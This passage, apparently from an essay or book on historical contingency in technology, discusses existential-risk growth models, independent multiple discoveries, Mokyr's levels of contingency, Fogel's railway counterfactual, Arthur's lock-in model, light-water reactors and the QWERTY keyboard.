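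In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose that the world has to pass through a stage of technology at which the hazard is 0.2 per cent a year, and that this takes 50 years. The stage adds 0.1 to the cumulative risk, and humanity has a 90.5 per cent chance of getting through it. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 95.1 per cent. Faster progress therefore makes humanity safer in this model, though people living at the time may conclude the opposite because they see the danger increase faster. They would have had to go through the stage anyway, and they reach it and leave it sooner.

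So faster progress can never raise the total risk in this version. If technology eventually makes the world safe enough, the area under the curve is finite and faster progress shrinks it. If it doesn't, the area is infinite, a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that. Stopping is the worst option, because even a small hazard that never goes away will eventually produce a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

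This version gives no reason to believe that the hazard will ever fall, as the paper acknowledges. The paper therefore adds a planner who can give up some consumption to make technology safer. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner accepts some danger. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less and the future they stand to lose is worth more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard can therefore rise and later fall. The paper calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economists' curve on which a problem worsens early in economic growth and then improves. In the main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

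One illustration of the model assumes growth of 2 per cent a year, a present hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year and a peak about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65 per cent. A sudden jump that put all technology ten years ahead would remove the next ten years from the hazard curve and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain from an extraordinary jump, and some of the inputs were chosen to make the illustration clear. But it multiplies the expected value of the whole future by about 1.011, so for a sufficiently long future it would be worth far more than the ten-year shift itself.

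The result is less clear for transition risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent by making the hazard depend on how fast technology is changing. If progress doubles in speed, people spend half as long at each level of technology, so total risk is unchanged if the yearly hazard also doubles. This happens in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology carries its own risk no matter how many others people are developing. If the hazard rises with the square of the speed, it quadruples and total risk doubles. If it rises only with the square root, total risk falls by about 29 per cent.

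Faster progress can more easily reduce this kind of risk once the planner is added, because the planner spends more on safety when the hazard is higher. Part of this effect comes from assuming that the same spending protects against several dangers at once. The paper describes this assumption as reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many risky experiments are under way. It is not reasonable for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

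The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is more guarded about speed than the earlier version. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". But if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiment, faster growth adds transition risk while it reduces state risk (passage reprinted on a business blog, 2PM, *Strategy*, 2026). There may then be a best speed, above which further acceleration raises total risk, and how close the world is to that speed is an empirical matter.

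The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considered it the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But the danger in that model came from consumption, and he thought the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their new model is robust to this criticism, and its hazard does depend directly on technology. The weaker point now seems to be the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' actual response to such risks is far from optimal, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

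### What a pure shift assumes

All of these calculations are simple because they assume that everything moves together. Ord's advancement shifts the whole curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result requires every determinant of the hazard rate to speed up equally. In practice, people fund particular projects, and a project that brings one development forward may leave the dates of others unchanged and so change the order of events.

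Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how much it can matter whether protection keeps pace with dangerous technology. The hazard is the product of two quantities. One represents dangerous technology and grows over time. The other represents protective policies and tools, and falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time, however fast the technology advances. If the first quantity is the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 per cent. If only the dangerous technology speeds up, so that the first quantity grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The same acceleration would have done no harm if protection had kept pace.

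Ord therefore separates advancing all progress from differential progress, which means advancing some kinds relative to others. He is open to the argument that differential progress could make the future much better, but he points out that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything.

The same assumption matters for much smaller events. The minister's grant helps the town whose wells run dry in 1947 only because it does not change the date of the drought. If a pure shift moved everything five years earlier, the drought would come in 1942 and the machine, arriving in 1945, would still be three years too late. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder's method can handle the real case if we treat the town's survival as a separate feature with its own duration. The machine may then be one-eleventh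 contingent on the grant, while the town's survival after 1947 is entirely contingent on it.

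## Evidence that inventions arrive sooner or later anyway

A choice can change when an invention arrives and nothing else if history later returns to the course it would have taken anyway. This return is called reconvergence. The main evidence that it happens with inventions is that several people have often made the same invention independently.

### How a history can return to its course

Mokyr thinks an economy probably has several stable paths, unlike a marble in a bowl, which can settle in only one place. A small event can therefore decide which path an economy follows, although some accidents have only temporary effects. The First World War interrupted Europe's rising incomes and closer economic integration, and its economies took three decades or more to return to that path. But a few spores of potato blight that crossed the Atlantic by ship in 1845 had lasting effects on the populations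 of both Ireland and the United States.

An altered history returns to its original course only if something brings it back. Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, use the term "second-order counterfactuals" for later events that could do this. For example, the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that Spain could have landed an army in England in 1588 and would almost certainly have conquered the country. But the next Spanish king was a much weaker ruler with an overstretched empire, and they expect that England would soon have broken free. That recovery is as conjectural as the conquest. Even if they are right about it, England might have regained its independence but not its Protestant church, so a history can return to its original course in one respect and not in another.

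An outcome is overdetermined when it has several sufficient causes, so that removing one does not prevent it. The arrival of a machine is overdetermined if two laboratories are each about to finish it. If the second laboratory takes up the problem only after the first has burned down, its work is instead a second-order counterfactual. Lists of independent inventors are mostly evidence of overdetermination, because they show who else was already at work.

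### Inventions that several people made

"Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. They include the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Ogburn explained these cases by arguing that inventors combine materials and ideas that their culture already has.

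The sociologist Robert Merton thought the list understated the case. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made only once need special explanation. Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished when he died, and other scientists rediscovered them. A scientist who learns that somebody else has solved a problem may also drop it, so only one name appears in the record. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, mentions an American agency, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, that existed partly to spare scientists the distress of learning, with a manuscript ready to send, that someone else had done the work.

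This theory still allows for genius. Merton defines a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries would eventually have been made by others, but only by a large number of less gifted scientists between them. His evidence is that undoubted geniuses made many discoveries that other scientists also made independently. On this account, the early death of a genius would delay many results by different amounts, and so change the order in which they arrived.

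Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber also counted how many people had shared each of 264 multiple discoveries. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared their figures with a simple model in which a thousand blindfolded men each reach once into a tree that holds a thousand apples, and several men may grab the same apple.

| Number of discoverers, or of hands on an apple | Discoveries in Merton and Barber's sample | Apples in Price's model |
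|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| One | Left out of the sample | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five or more | 17 | 4 |

The model fits the data well for discoveries with up to four discoverers and poorly beyond that. Each apple represents a possible discovery. By chance alone, more than one person picks many of the same apples, yet more than a third of the apples go unpicked. The same data could therefore come from a world in which scientists miss many discoveries within their reach.

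Apples missed in the first round stay on the tree. If a thousand men reach again in the same way, about 135 of the original apples remain untouched, and about 50 remain after a third round. The model supports the claim that most discoveries come sooner or later, but not that any particular one had to come when it did. It assumes that people keep reaching and that every apple is equally easy to find.

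### How common independent discovery is

The measured rate of duplicate discovery depends on what counts as a duplicate. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed some 1,700 American academic scientists for *Competition in Science* (1974), and well over half said that someone else had published one of their results first at least once. That is a rate per career, so it doesn't mean that most discoveries are made twice. It also relies on the scientists' own judgement that the other result was the same as theirs.

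*Scooped!*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, avoids that problem by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists usually deposit the structure of a molecule before their paper comes out. The archive shows when two teams had worked out the same structure independently. Most of the teams that lost such races still published their results. For these molecules, a real rival team had already finished the work, so without the winner the delay would have been short. But solving the structure of a protein that others have already identified as important is a well-defined task, and it probably attracts more duplication than most research.

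Patent data give both very low and very high estimates of how often people invent the same thing independently. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent, and the patent office held an interference proceeding when two parties claimed the same invention. Far fewer than 1 per cent of applications led to an interference. But Christopher Cotropia and Mark Lemley reported in *Copying in Patent Law* (2009) that only about a tenth of the complaints they sampled accused the defendant of copying, and that courts established copying in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. This suggests that most defendants had developed the technology independently.

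Both figures are imperfect measures. An interference required nearly identical claims at nearly the same time, which excludes a rival who was five years behind. Lawsuits involve only patents that somebody thought worth suing over, and plaintiffs may not allege copying because they can win without proving it. A broad patent can also cover a device that works quite differently from the inventor's own.

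### The same invention in different forms

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that Ogburn and Thomas had often put different inventions under one general name. James Rumsey's steamboat, for example, was driven by a jet of water, while Robert Fulton's used paddle wheels. Somebody would very likely have built a steam-powered boat even without Rumsey and Fulton, but it doesn't follow that somebody else would have built Fulton's boat.

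The historian Edward Constant made a similar point about steam turbines in a 1978 article on the diversity of technological multiples. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons each developed a steam turbine in the 1880s. De Laval's sent jets of steam against a single wheel, which had to spin extremely fast. Parsons divided the drop in pressure among many rows of blades, so his turbine could run more slowly and be built large enough for power stations and ships. To argue that de Laval would have replaced Parsons, one has to explain how de Laval's turbine would have come to do the same work.

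A defender of inevitability can reply that these differences disappear at a more general level of description. Power stations needed something better than piston engines, and several other engineers were working on turbines. This is a fair reply if the claim is only that large turbines would have come anyway, but it leaves open whether their lasting form depended on who developed them first. A list of multiples can therefore be good evidence that a choice changed only when a general kind of machine arrived, but very weak evidence about the machine's design.

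The lists of multiple discoveries also leave out the people who tried and failed. Merton acknowledged this, and said that nobody knows how many competent scientists must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Suppose that five teams work independently on a problem, each with a 30 per cent chance of solving it within ten years. There is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and a 47 per cent chance that at least two will, enough for the discovery to go on a list. The discovery looks inevitable because five teams are trying, and if a government funds only one of them to avoid duplication, the chance of a solution falls to 30 per cent. Merton warned that a policy against "wasteful duplication" could make discoveries much less certain, at least for a time.

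### Three points at which technology could have gone differently

Mokyr accepts that lists of multiples show that an invention was very likely given what people knew at the time, but not that it was inevitable, because the knowledge itself might not have existed. He calls the knowledge of nature that a technique relies on the technique's epistemic base, and he includes craft experience and geography in it as well as science. He separates three levels of contingency: whether the knowledge arises, whether somebody turns it into a technique, and whether people choose to use that technique.

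The first two levels can be combined in a formula. Let *K* be the event that the knowledge arises and *T* the event that somebody invents the technique. Then

P(*T*) = P(*T* given *K*) × P(*K*) + P(*T* given not *K*) × P(not *K*).

Suppose a technique has a 95 per cent chance of being invented if certain knowledge exists and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't, and that the knowledge had only a 10 per cent chance of arising. The technique's overall probability is 0.095 + 0.009, or about 10 per cent. Historians who looked only at the period after the knowledge arose would find many independent inventors and might conclude that the technique had been inevitable.

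Mokyr also points out that a long chain of likely steps can be much less likely as a whole. If each of ten steps is 95 per cent likely given the one before, the whole chain is only about 60 per cent likely. So he can say that Western industrialisation was improbable as seen from 1400 but not from 1800.

Mokyr's best worked example is the electric telegraph. Hans Oersted found that an electric current turns a compass needle, and later inventors used this effect to send signals. Mokyr asks what people would have used to send messages if parts of this knowledge had been missing.

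| Missing knowledge | Likely means of sending messages quickly |
|---|---|
| None | Electromagnetic telegraph |
| The link between electricity and magnetism | Telegraph that uses the chemical effects of a current |
| Any way to produce a steady current | Improved semaphore, with signals passed between towers |

The French semaphore network and its offshoots covered 5,000 miles at their peak, and in good conditions a signal travelled from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, while a rider took two days. Semaphore would have been a worse system than the electric telegraph, but as Mokyr says, nobody would have known. In every row of the table, people would have found some way to send fast messages, so Oersted's discovery affected only the form that technology took.

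Mokyr judges whether the knowledge itself was likely to arise by comparing Europe with China, which developed a large body of natural knowledge separately. Chinese scholars knew by the ninth century that a compass needle does not point exactly to geographical north, but they did not connect magnetism with electricity, and he doubts they would have without Western influence. He thinks Chinese inventors could well have come upon hot-air balloons, aspirin or Bessemer steel, which need little theory, but not the microprocessor.

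This comparison is weaker evidence than the case of the telegraph. China is only one case, and Western science arrived before anyone could see where the Chinese path led. Historians cannot tell from the record whether China would never have discovered electromagnetism or would have needed another 500 years. Mokyr contrasts scientific knowledge with America, which would have been in the same place if Columbus had not sailed. If laws of nature are like America, people would probably have found them eventually, perhaps after a very long delay. Mokyr regards whether they are like America as an unsettled question in the philosophy of science.

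Anaesthesia shows that a discovery can go unapplied for centuries. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and in 1799 Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. But the first surgeon to operate with ether was Crawford Long, in Georgia in 1842. Within five years Horace Wells had used nitrous oxide, William Morton had extracted a tooth under ether and James Simpson had discovered the effects of chloroform. Mokyr doesn't take this cluster as evidence that the time was ripe, since the technique needed no new theory and could have arrived a century earlier. The independent inventors show that someone else would have introduced anaesthesia in the 1840s if Long hadn't, but not that it had to wait until then.

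The third level is selection. By the end of the First World War, engineers had three workable ways to transmit continuous radio waves: an electric arc, a high-frequency alternator and the vacuum tube. The vacuum tube became dominant, but Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why radio could not have developed from either of the others. When a design's popularity is itself a reason to choose it, a small early advantage may lead to lock-in. Rulers and religious authorities also influence selection. Tokugawa Japan banned firearms, and religious rules kept the printing press out of the Islamic world for centuries.

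Mokyr does not think every difference in technological outcome matters. He believes the West's economic and political success would have been much the same if it had chosen airships over aeroplanes. His position is therefore closer to reconvergence than his emphasis on accident suggests, at least for broad results and a fixed body of knowledge.

The philosopher Ian James Kidd goes further in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility* (2015), arguing that nobody could know enough to establish that a scientific result was inevitable. The weaker claim that it was inevitable given certain conditions is trivial, because those conditions were contingent too. Critics usually challenge people on his side to "put up or shut up" by producing the alternative science that might have developed. Kidd replies that a science takes generations of organised work, so one person's failure to invent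 another shows nothing about whether one was possible.

That reply is sound, but the charge of triviality seems too strong. Someone judging the minister's grant for the seawater machine needs to know what would have followed from the chemistry of 1940 without the grant. They don't need to know whether that chemistry was inevitable, because the minister could not have changed it. A conditional claim is therefore the right kind for judging a single choice, and the evidence from multiples bears directly on it.

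### America without the railways

The economic historian Robert Fogel tested the view, held by many historians, that railways were indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he estimated how much more it would have cost to move the farm products of 1890 by water and wagon, without railways. He called this difference the social saving of the railways.

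Freight rates from the Midwest to the East and South were lower by water than by rail. Fogel therefore added the costs that the rates left out, such as damaged cargo, extra loading and unloading, wagon trips to and from the water, and the larger stocks merchants would have needed because canals froze in winter. The social saving on these shipments came to about 73 million dollars, or 0.6 per cent of gross national product. The saving on shorter trips from farms to local markets was larger, because many farms were far from water, and it brought the total for farm products to about 2.7 per cent. Fogel also argued that without railways Americans would have dug more canals and improved their roads, which would have reduced the loss.

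The method assumes that people would have shipped the same goods between the same places at the higher cost. Some people would instead have moved or bought goods closer to home, so Fogel regarded the social saving as an upper limit on the direct loss.

The economy was then growing by roughly 4 per cent a year, so a shortfall of 2.7 per cent means that without railways the United States would have reached the same output about eight months later. Fogel later put the social saving for all freight at just under 5 per cent, or a little over a year's growth. The absence of the railway therefore looks like contingency of timing, but only for national output. The technology itself would have taken a different form, with canals and wagons used in place of trains.

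Treating the loss as a delay also assumes that railways raised the level of output without changing its rate of growth. If growth had been 0.2 percentage points slower without them for the fifty years before 1890, output would have been nearly 10 per cent lower. That is a delay of about two and a half years, and the gap would still have been widening. The economist Paul David objected in 1969 that the social saving leaves out the effects of cheap transport on firms, which can serve larger markets and produce at lower cost. Critics also doubted that canals could have carried so much more traffic at 1890 freight rates.

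Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question in a 2016 paper, measuring how railways changed each county's access to markets and how that access affected the price of its farmland. They estimated that without railways American farmland would have been worth 60 per cent less in 1890, an annual loss of about 3.2 per cent of gross national product. This is close to Fogel's 2.7 per cent, although they found that his extra canals would have recovered little of the loss. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg extended the analysis to manufacturing and found much larger gains, because railways brought more labour and capital to places that had been using too little of both. Fogel's estimate therefore holds up reasonably well for farming, but it probably understates railways' effect on the whole economy.

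Fogel suggested that without railways, engineers might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected in *Logic and Society* (1978) that any such suggestion needs a theory of how inventions come about, and that a good theory would also predict the railway. By the early nineteenth century steam engines were pumping water out of mines and horses were pulling wagons along rails, so American engineers inventive enough to produce the motor car early would probably have produced the locomotive too.

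## How early choices fix the form of a technology

When several inventors are close to the same goal, at least one will probably reach it, but any of several designs may become the standard. In the 1890s, for example, car makers were trying steam, electricity and petrol. If each purchase makes a design more attractive to the next buyer, the winning design can depend on what the first few buyers happen to choose.

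Economists say a technology has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Engineers learn from the machines already in use and improve them, and a design may also become more useful when others have it, because people can share skills, parts or recordings. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

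### Two designs and two kinds of buyer

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a contest between two designs with increasing returns. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

In the model, designs A and B compete to replace an outdated machine. When a buyer's old machine wears out, the buyer chooses the design with the higher payoff and keeps it. Half of the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. They arrive in random order. Arthur doesn't claim that the order has no causes, only that it depends on events too small for an observer to know about. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs might be:

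| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + number of earlier A buyers | 7.5 + number of earlier B buyers |
| Type S | 7.5 + number of earlier A buyers | 10 + number of earlier B buyers |

Suppose the first three buyers are all type R. Each takes A, so A has a lead of three. If a type S buyer comes next, A offers 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 and B only 10, so this buyer takes A despite naturally preferring B. Every later buyer does the same, and A's lead can only grow. A lead of two would not have been enough, since A would have offered 9.5. The same eight people can therefore produce very different markets:

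| Order of arrival | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R S R R R S S S | A B A A A A A A | A wins |
| S R S S S R R R | B A B B B B B B | B wins |
| R S R S R S R S | A B A B A B A B | Still undecided |

Each row has four buyers of each type, and their preferences never change. Of the 70 orders in which the two types could arrive, A wins in eight, B wins in eight, and neither has won by the end in the other 54. If buyers keep arriving at random, one design takes over after nine arrivals on average.

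A's chance of winning is one half at the start, two thirds when it is one buyer ahead and five sixths when it is two ahead. In general, if A takes over at a lead of *m* and B at a lead of *n*, A's chance when it leads by *x* is (*n* + *x*) / (*m* + *n*). The first buyer therefore changes A's chance by about 17 percentage points, while a buyer who arrives after one design has taken over can't change it.

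The technology that wins need not be the better design. Suppose that all buyers are alike, and that A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each purchase, while B starts at 8 but gains 2. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after that. The first ten buyers receive a total value of 145, but they would have received 170 if they had all taken B. None of them made a mistake, because B would have been worth only 8 to any buyer who chose it alone.

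Changing course also becomes more expensive. At the start, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 to the first buyer and a token payment to the second would have led everyone to choose B. After ten purchases of A, the next buyer gets 20 from A and 8 from B, and subsidies would have to total more than 42, spread over several buyers, before people would choose B without help. This is lock-in, a state that has become very costly or impossible to leave, even for a better alternative.

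Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If each purchase in the first example lowered a design's payoff by 1, type R buyers would switch to B as soon as A was three ahead, and type S buyers would switch to A as soon as B was three ahead. Neither design could lead by more than three, so after a thousand purchases they would share the market almost evenly, whatever the order of arrival. Early accidents would stop mattering, as they do for Beatty's marble in its bowl. Whether a technology's history reconverges can therefore depend on whether returns increase or diminish.

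In Arthur's model, buyers can't wait, don't look ahead and choose between designs that nobody owns. He expected forecasts would usually strengthen lock-in, since people adopt a standard they think others will adopt. The owner of a better design could weaken lock-in by selling the design cheaply at first and recovering the money later. Two designs can also coexist if both stop improving with use, or if they suit different conditions. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton.

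### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power stations are a harder test than Arthur's imaginary machines, because there are few buyers and each purchase is very large. In most reactors, a moderator slows the neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant carries away the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. But ordinary water also absorbs neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Graphite and heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, absorb fewer neutrons, so a reactor that uses either can run on natural uranium.

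Light-water reactors now dominate the nuclear industry, but according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to win in the first years of civilian nuclear power. The economist Robin Cowan traced the reversal largely to the US Navy in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990).

The Navy wanted submarines that could stay under water for long periods, so it needed a reactor small enough to fit inside one. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, favoured pressurised light water, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea with a light-water reactor in 1955. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in another submarine, but replaced it after it leaked. A compact reactor made sense for a submarine, but a power station does not need to be so small.

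The American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. American engineers knew the light-water design best, so Rickover's group and the manufacturer Westinghouse built a light-water plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, was testing other designs too, but they were further from ready. In the mid-1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse offered power companies complete light-water plants at fixed prices. The manufacturers lost heavily on these contracts but gained orders and experience. Cowan argues that light water had a large head start when the civilian market appeared, and was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready.

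Cowan also published a model in 1991 that suits reactors better than Arthur's, because in it nobody knows at first which technology is best. As Liebowitz and Margolis describe it in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, each trial of a technology both improves the technology and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. Buyers may therefore keep choosing a familiar design while a better one remains untested. A power company that must keep its customers supplied has good reason to prefer a design with a known record.

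A head start can outweigh a moderate preference for a rival. Suppose that 60 per cent of power companies would naturally have preferred heavy water, and that a design takes over once it is three plants ahead. The formula for unequal odds in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives heavy water a 77 per cent chance of winning from an even start. If light water starts two plants ahead, heavy water's chance falls to 37 per cent. These figures show that Cowan's explanation doesn't require power companies to have been indifferent between designs, though they don't estimate what would have happened in the 1950s.

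It is harder to show that light water was a worse choice. Cowan cites a widespread view that it was inferior to other designs, but the record of the rivals is mixed. Britain built advanced gas-cooled reactors, and the first station, Dungeness B, took about two decades to complete. The delay could mean that gas cooling was the poorer technology or that British engineers had too few plants to learn from. The same difficulty arises whenever experience improves a technology, because the losing design never gets the experience that would show how good it could have become.

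Lock-in was also less complete than Arthur's basic model implies. France switched from its gas-cooled design to light water in 1969, and Britain later built a light-water plant, but Canada kept its heavy-water reactors and exported them. A government that protects its own industry can keep a design in use after most other buyers have abandoned it.

If everything had happened five years later, including the submarines and the rival designs, the order of events would have been the same, and the same reactor design would have won, to the extent that the order decided it. If only the naval programme had started five years later, the American government would have chosen a civilian design without the Navy's experience, at about the time Britain was opening its first gas-cooled station. Light water might still have won, because the United States already had uranium enrichment plants and had less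 need of a reactor that used natural uranium, but its chance would have been lower.

The effect of delaying only the civilian programme is less clear. Developers would have had more time to prove rival designs before power companies placed large orders, but the Navy would also have gained more experience with light-water reactors.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The typewriter keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in and the most disputed. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. On Sholes's machine, the metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The bars printed on the underside of the paper, so typists discovered a jam only when they lifted the carriage. Sholes reduced the jamming by rearranging the keys through trial and error,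 and mechanics at the arms manufacturer Remington largely finished the layout in 1873.

At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other makers had ways to avoid jamming altogether, such as putting the letters on a rotating sleeve. Two commercially successful machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had a keyboard whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which are enough to write over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY, and over the next ten years the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer it as an option.

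David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices used, and offices wanted machines most typists could use, so each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout more attractive. A manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily change her habits, so manufacturers adapted to them. David imagined typists with different preferences choosing in random order which layout to learn, much like Arthur's buyers, and concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

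As evidence that the system was wrong, he cited a rival keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. They judged QWERTY about as good as Dvorak's layout and better than most of its nineteenth-century competitors. Lieutenant August Dvorak himself wrote the Navy report, according to the website Engineer Guy, and MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard* calls the Navy experiments biased at best. In the 1950s, Earle Strong ran a properly controlled study for the US General Services Administration and found no case for retraining typists. Dvorak's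 supporters have since challenged that study, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Researchers have not shown that the two layouts are equally good, but the ten-day figure is unreliable.

The ten-day figure was also hard to reconcile with what employers did. David suggested that few firms would pay to teach typists a skill that they could take to another employer. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a firm would gain from retraining even a typist who left after a month. Computers have since removed most of the cost of changing a machine's layout. In the mid-1980s, the Apple IIc already had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak's layout. For most people using their own computers, the main obstacle is now the time it takes to learn Dvorak's, and few think it worthwhile.

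### Three degrees of path dependence

Economists call a process path-dependent if early events have a lasting influence on its result. Liebowitz and Margolis complained that people used the term for three claims of very different strength, and often treated evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a person who parts their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the result turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better and attainable option, either at the time or later, and failed to take it.

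The home video formats VHS and Beta can illustrate the three degrees of path dependence. If the two were equally good and VHS won by luck, the case is first-degree. If Beta later improved in ways that early buyers couldn't foresee, it is second-degree. If most buyers already preferred Beta but bought VHS because each didn't know the others preferred Beta too, it is third-degree. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was inferior.

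The claims about QWERTY can be separated in the same way:

| Degree | Claim about QWERTY | Support |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early events helped to decide which layout people still use | Fairly good |
| Second | QWERTY proved worse than a layout that nobody knew of when it won | Unproven |
| Third | People could gain by switching now but fail to do so | Very weak |

The first-degree claim has support beyond David's own history. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and simple search experiments to test stories about the keyboard's origins, and found strong support for the view that QWERTY was path-dependent. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that QWERTY was better than most of its early rivals. That would mean luck played a smaller part, but it doesn't show that QWERTY was the only good layout that could have won.

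The evidence against the third-degree claim extends beyond the keyboard. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 and never found participants stuck with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger of getting stuck exists more in theorists' minds than in real markets. That seems too strong, because laboratory participants have not spent years learning a skill they would have to give up. Still, the result counts against the idea that small early leads routinely trap people in bad choices, and those who believe in harmful lock-in need to show it case by case.

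QWERTY therefore remains a good example of contingency of outcome, but the outcome may not matter much. In MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder's terms, the layout has been very persistent and may be highly contingent, but its significance is close to zero if another layout would have been about as good.

### Electricity from fission and the type of reactor

The choice of reactor probably matters more than the choice of keyboard. Light-water reactors need enrichment plants, which can also produce material for bombs. Heavy-water reactors can do without enrichment, but operators can refuel many of them while they are running, which makes it easier to remove plutonium suitable for weapons. A world that had standardised on heavy water would have had different problems with safety and with controlling nuclear weapons.

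Different early choices could have kept light-water reactors from dominating nuclear power much more easily than they could have prevented nuclear electricity altogether. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, using graphite as the moderator and water as the coolant. Britain opened its gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, the American plant at Shippingport followed in 1957, and Canada had a heavy-water power reactor by 1962. These programmes all drew on the same wartime physics, so they were not fully independent. But by the early 1950s, removing any one of them would probably have delayed electricity from fission by only a few years.

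A technology's existence and its form can depend on the same decision to very different degrees. Suppose that without the Navy's programme, nuclear electricity would have begun two years later and still been in use a century after its real starting date. Its existence is then 2 per cent contingent on the Navy. Suppose also that the Navy's head start raised light water's chance of dominating from one half to five sixths, as a lead of two does in the small version of Arthur's model. Light water's expected period of dominance is then about 83 years with the Navy and 49 without it, so its dominance is about 41 per cent contingent on the Navy. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two percentages would be large under many other guesses. There is therefore a much better case for crediting the Navy with the dominance of the light-water reactor than with nuclear electricity, which the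 Navy mostly just brought forward.

Even if light water was the worse choice, the people who chose it may not have chosen badly. In the 1950s, nobody knew how the designs would compare after decades of use, which suggests second-degree path dependence. But in Cowan's 1991 model, a planner who valued information might have paid for more trials of the unfamiliar designs. Liebowitz and Margolis classify that situation as third-degree, because the error could in principle have been avoided. The American government was in something like the planner's position, since it was paying for several designs at once. To learn more before committing, it would have had to spend more on the rival designs or start civilian nuclear power later.

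## How small differences in date decide who controls a technology

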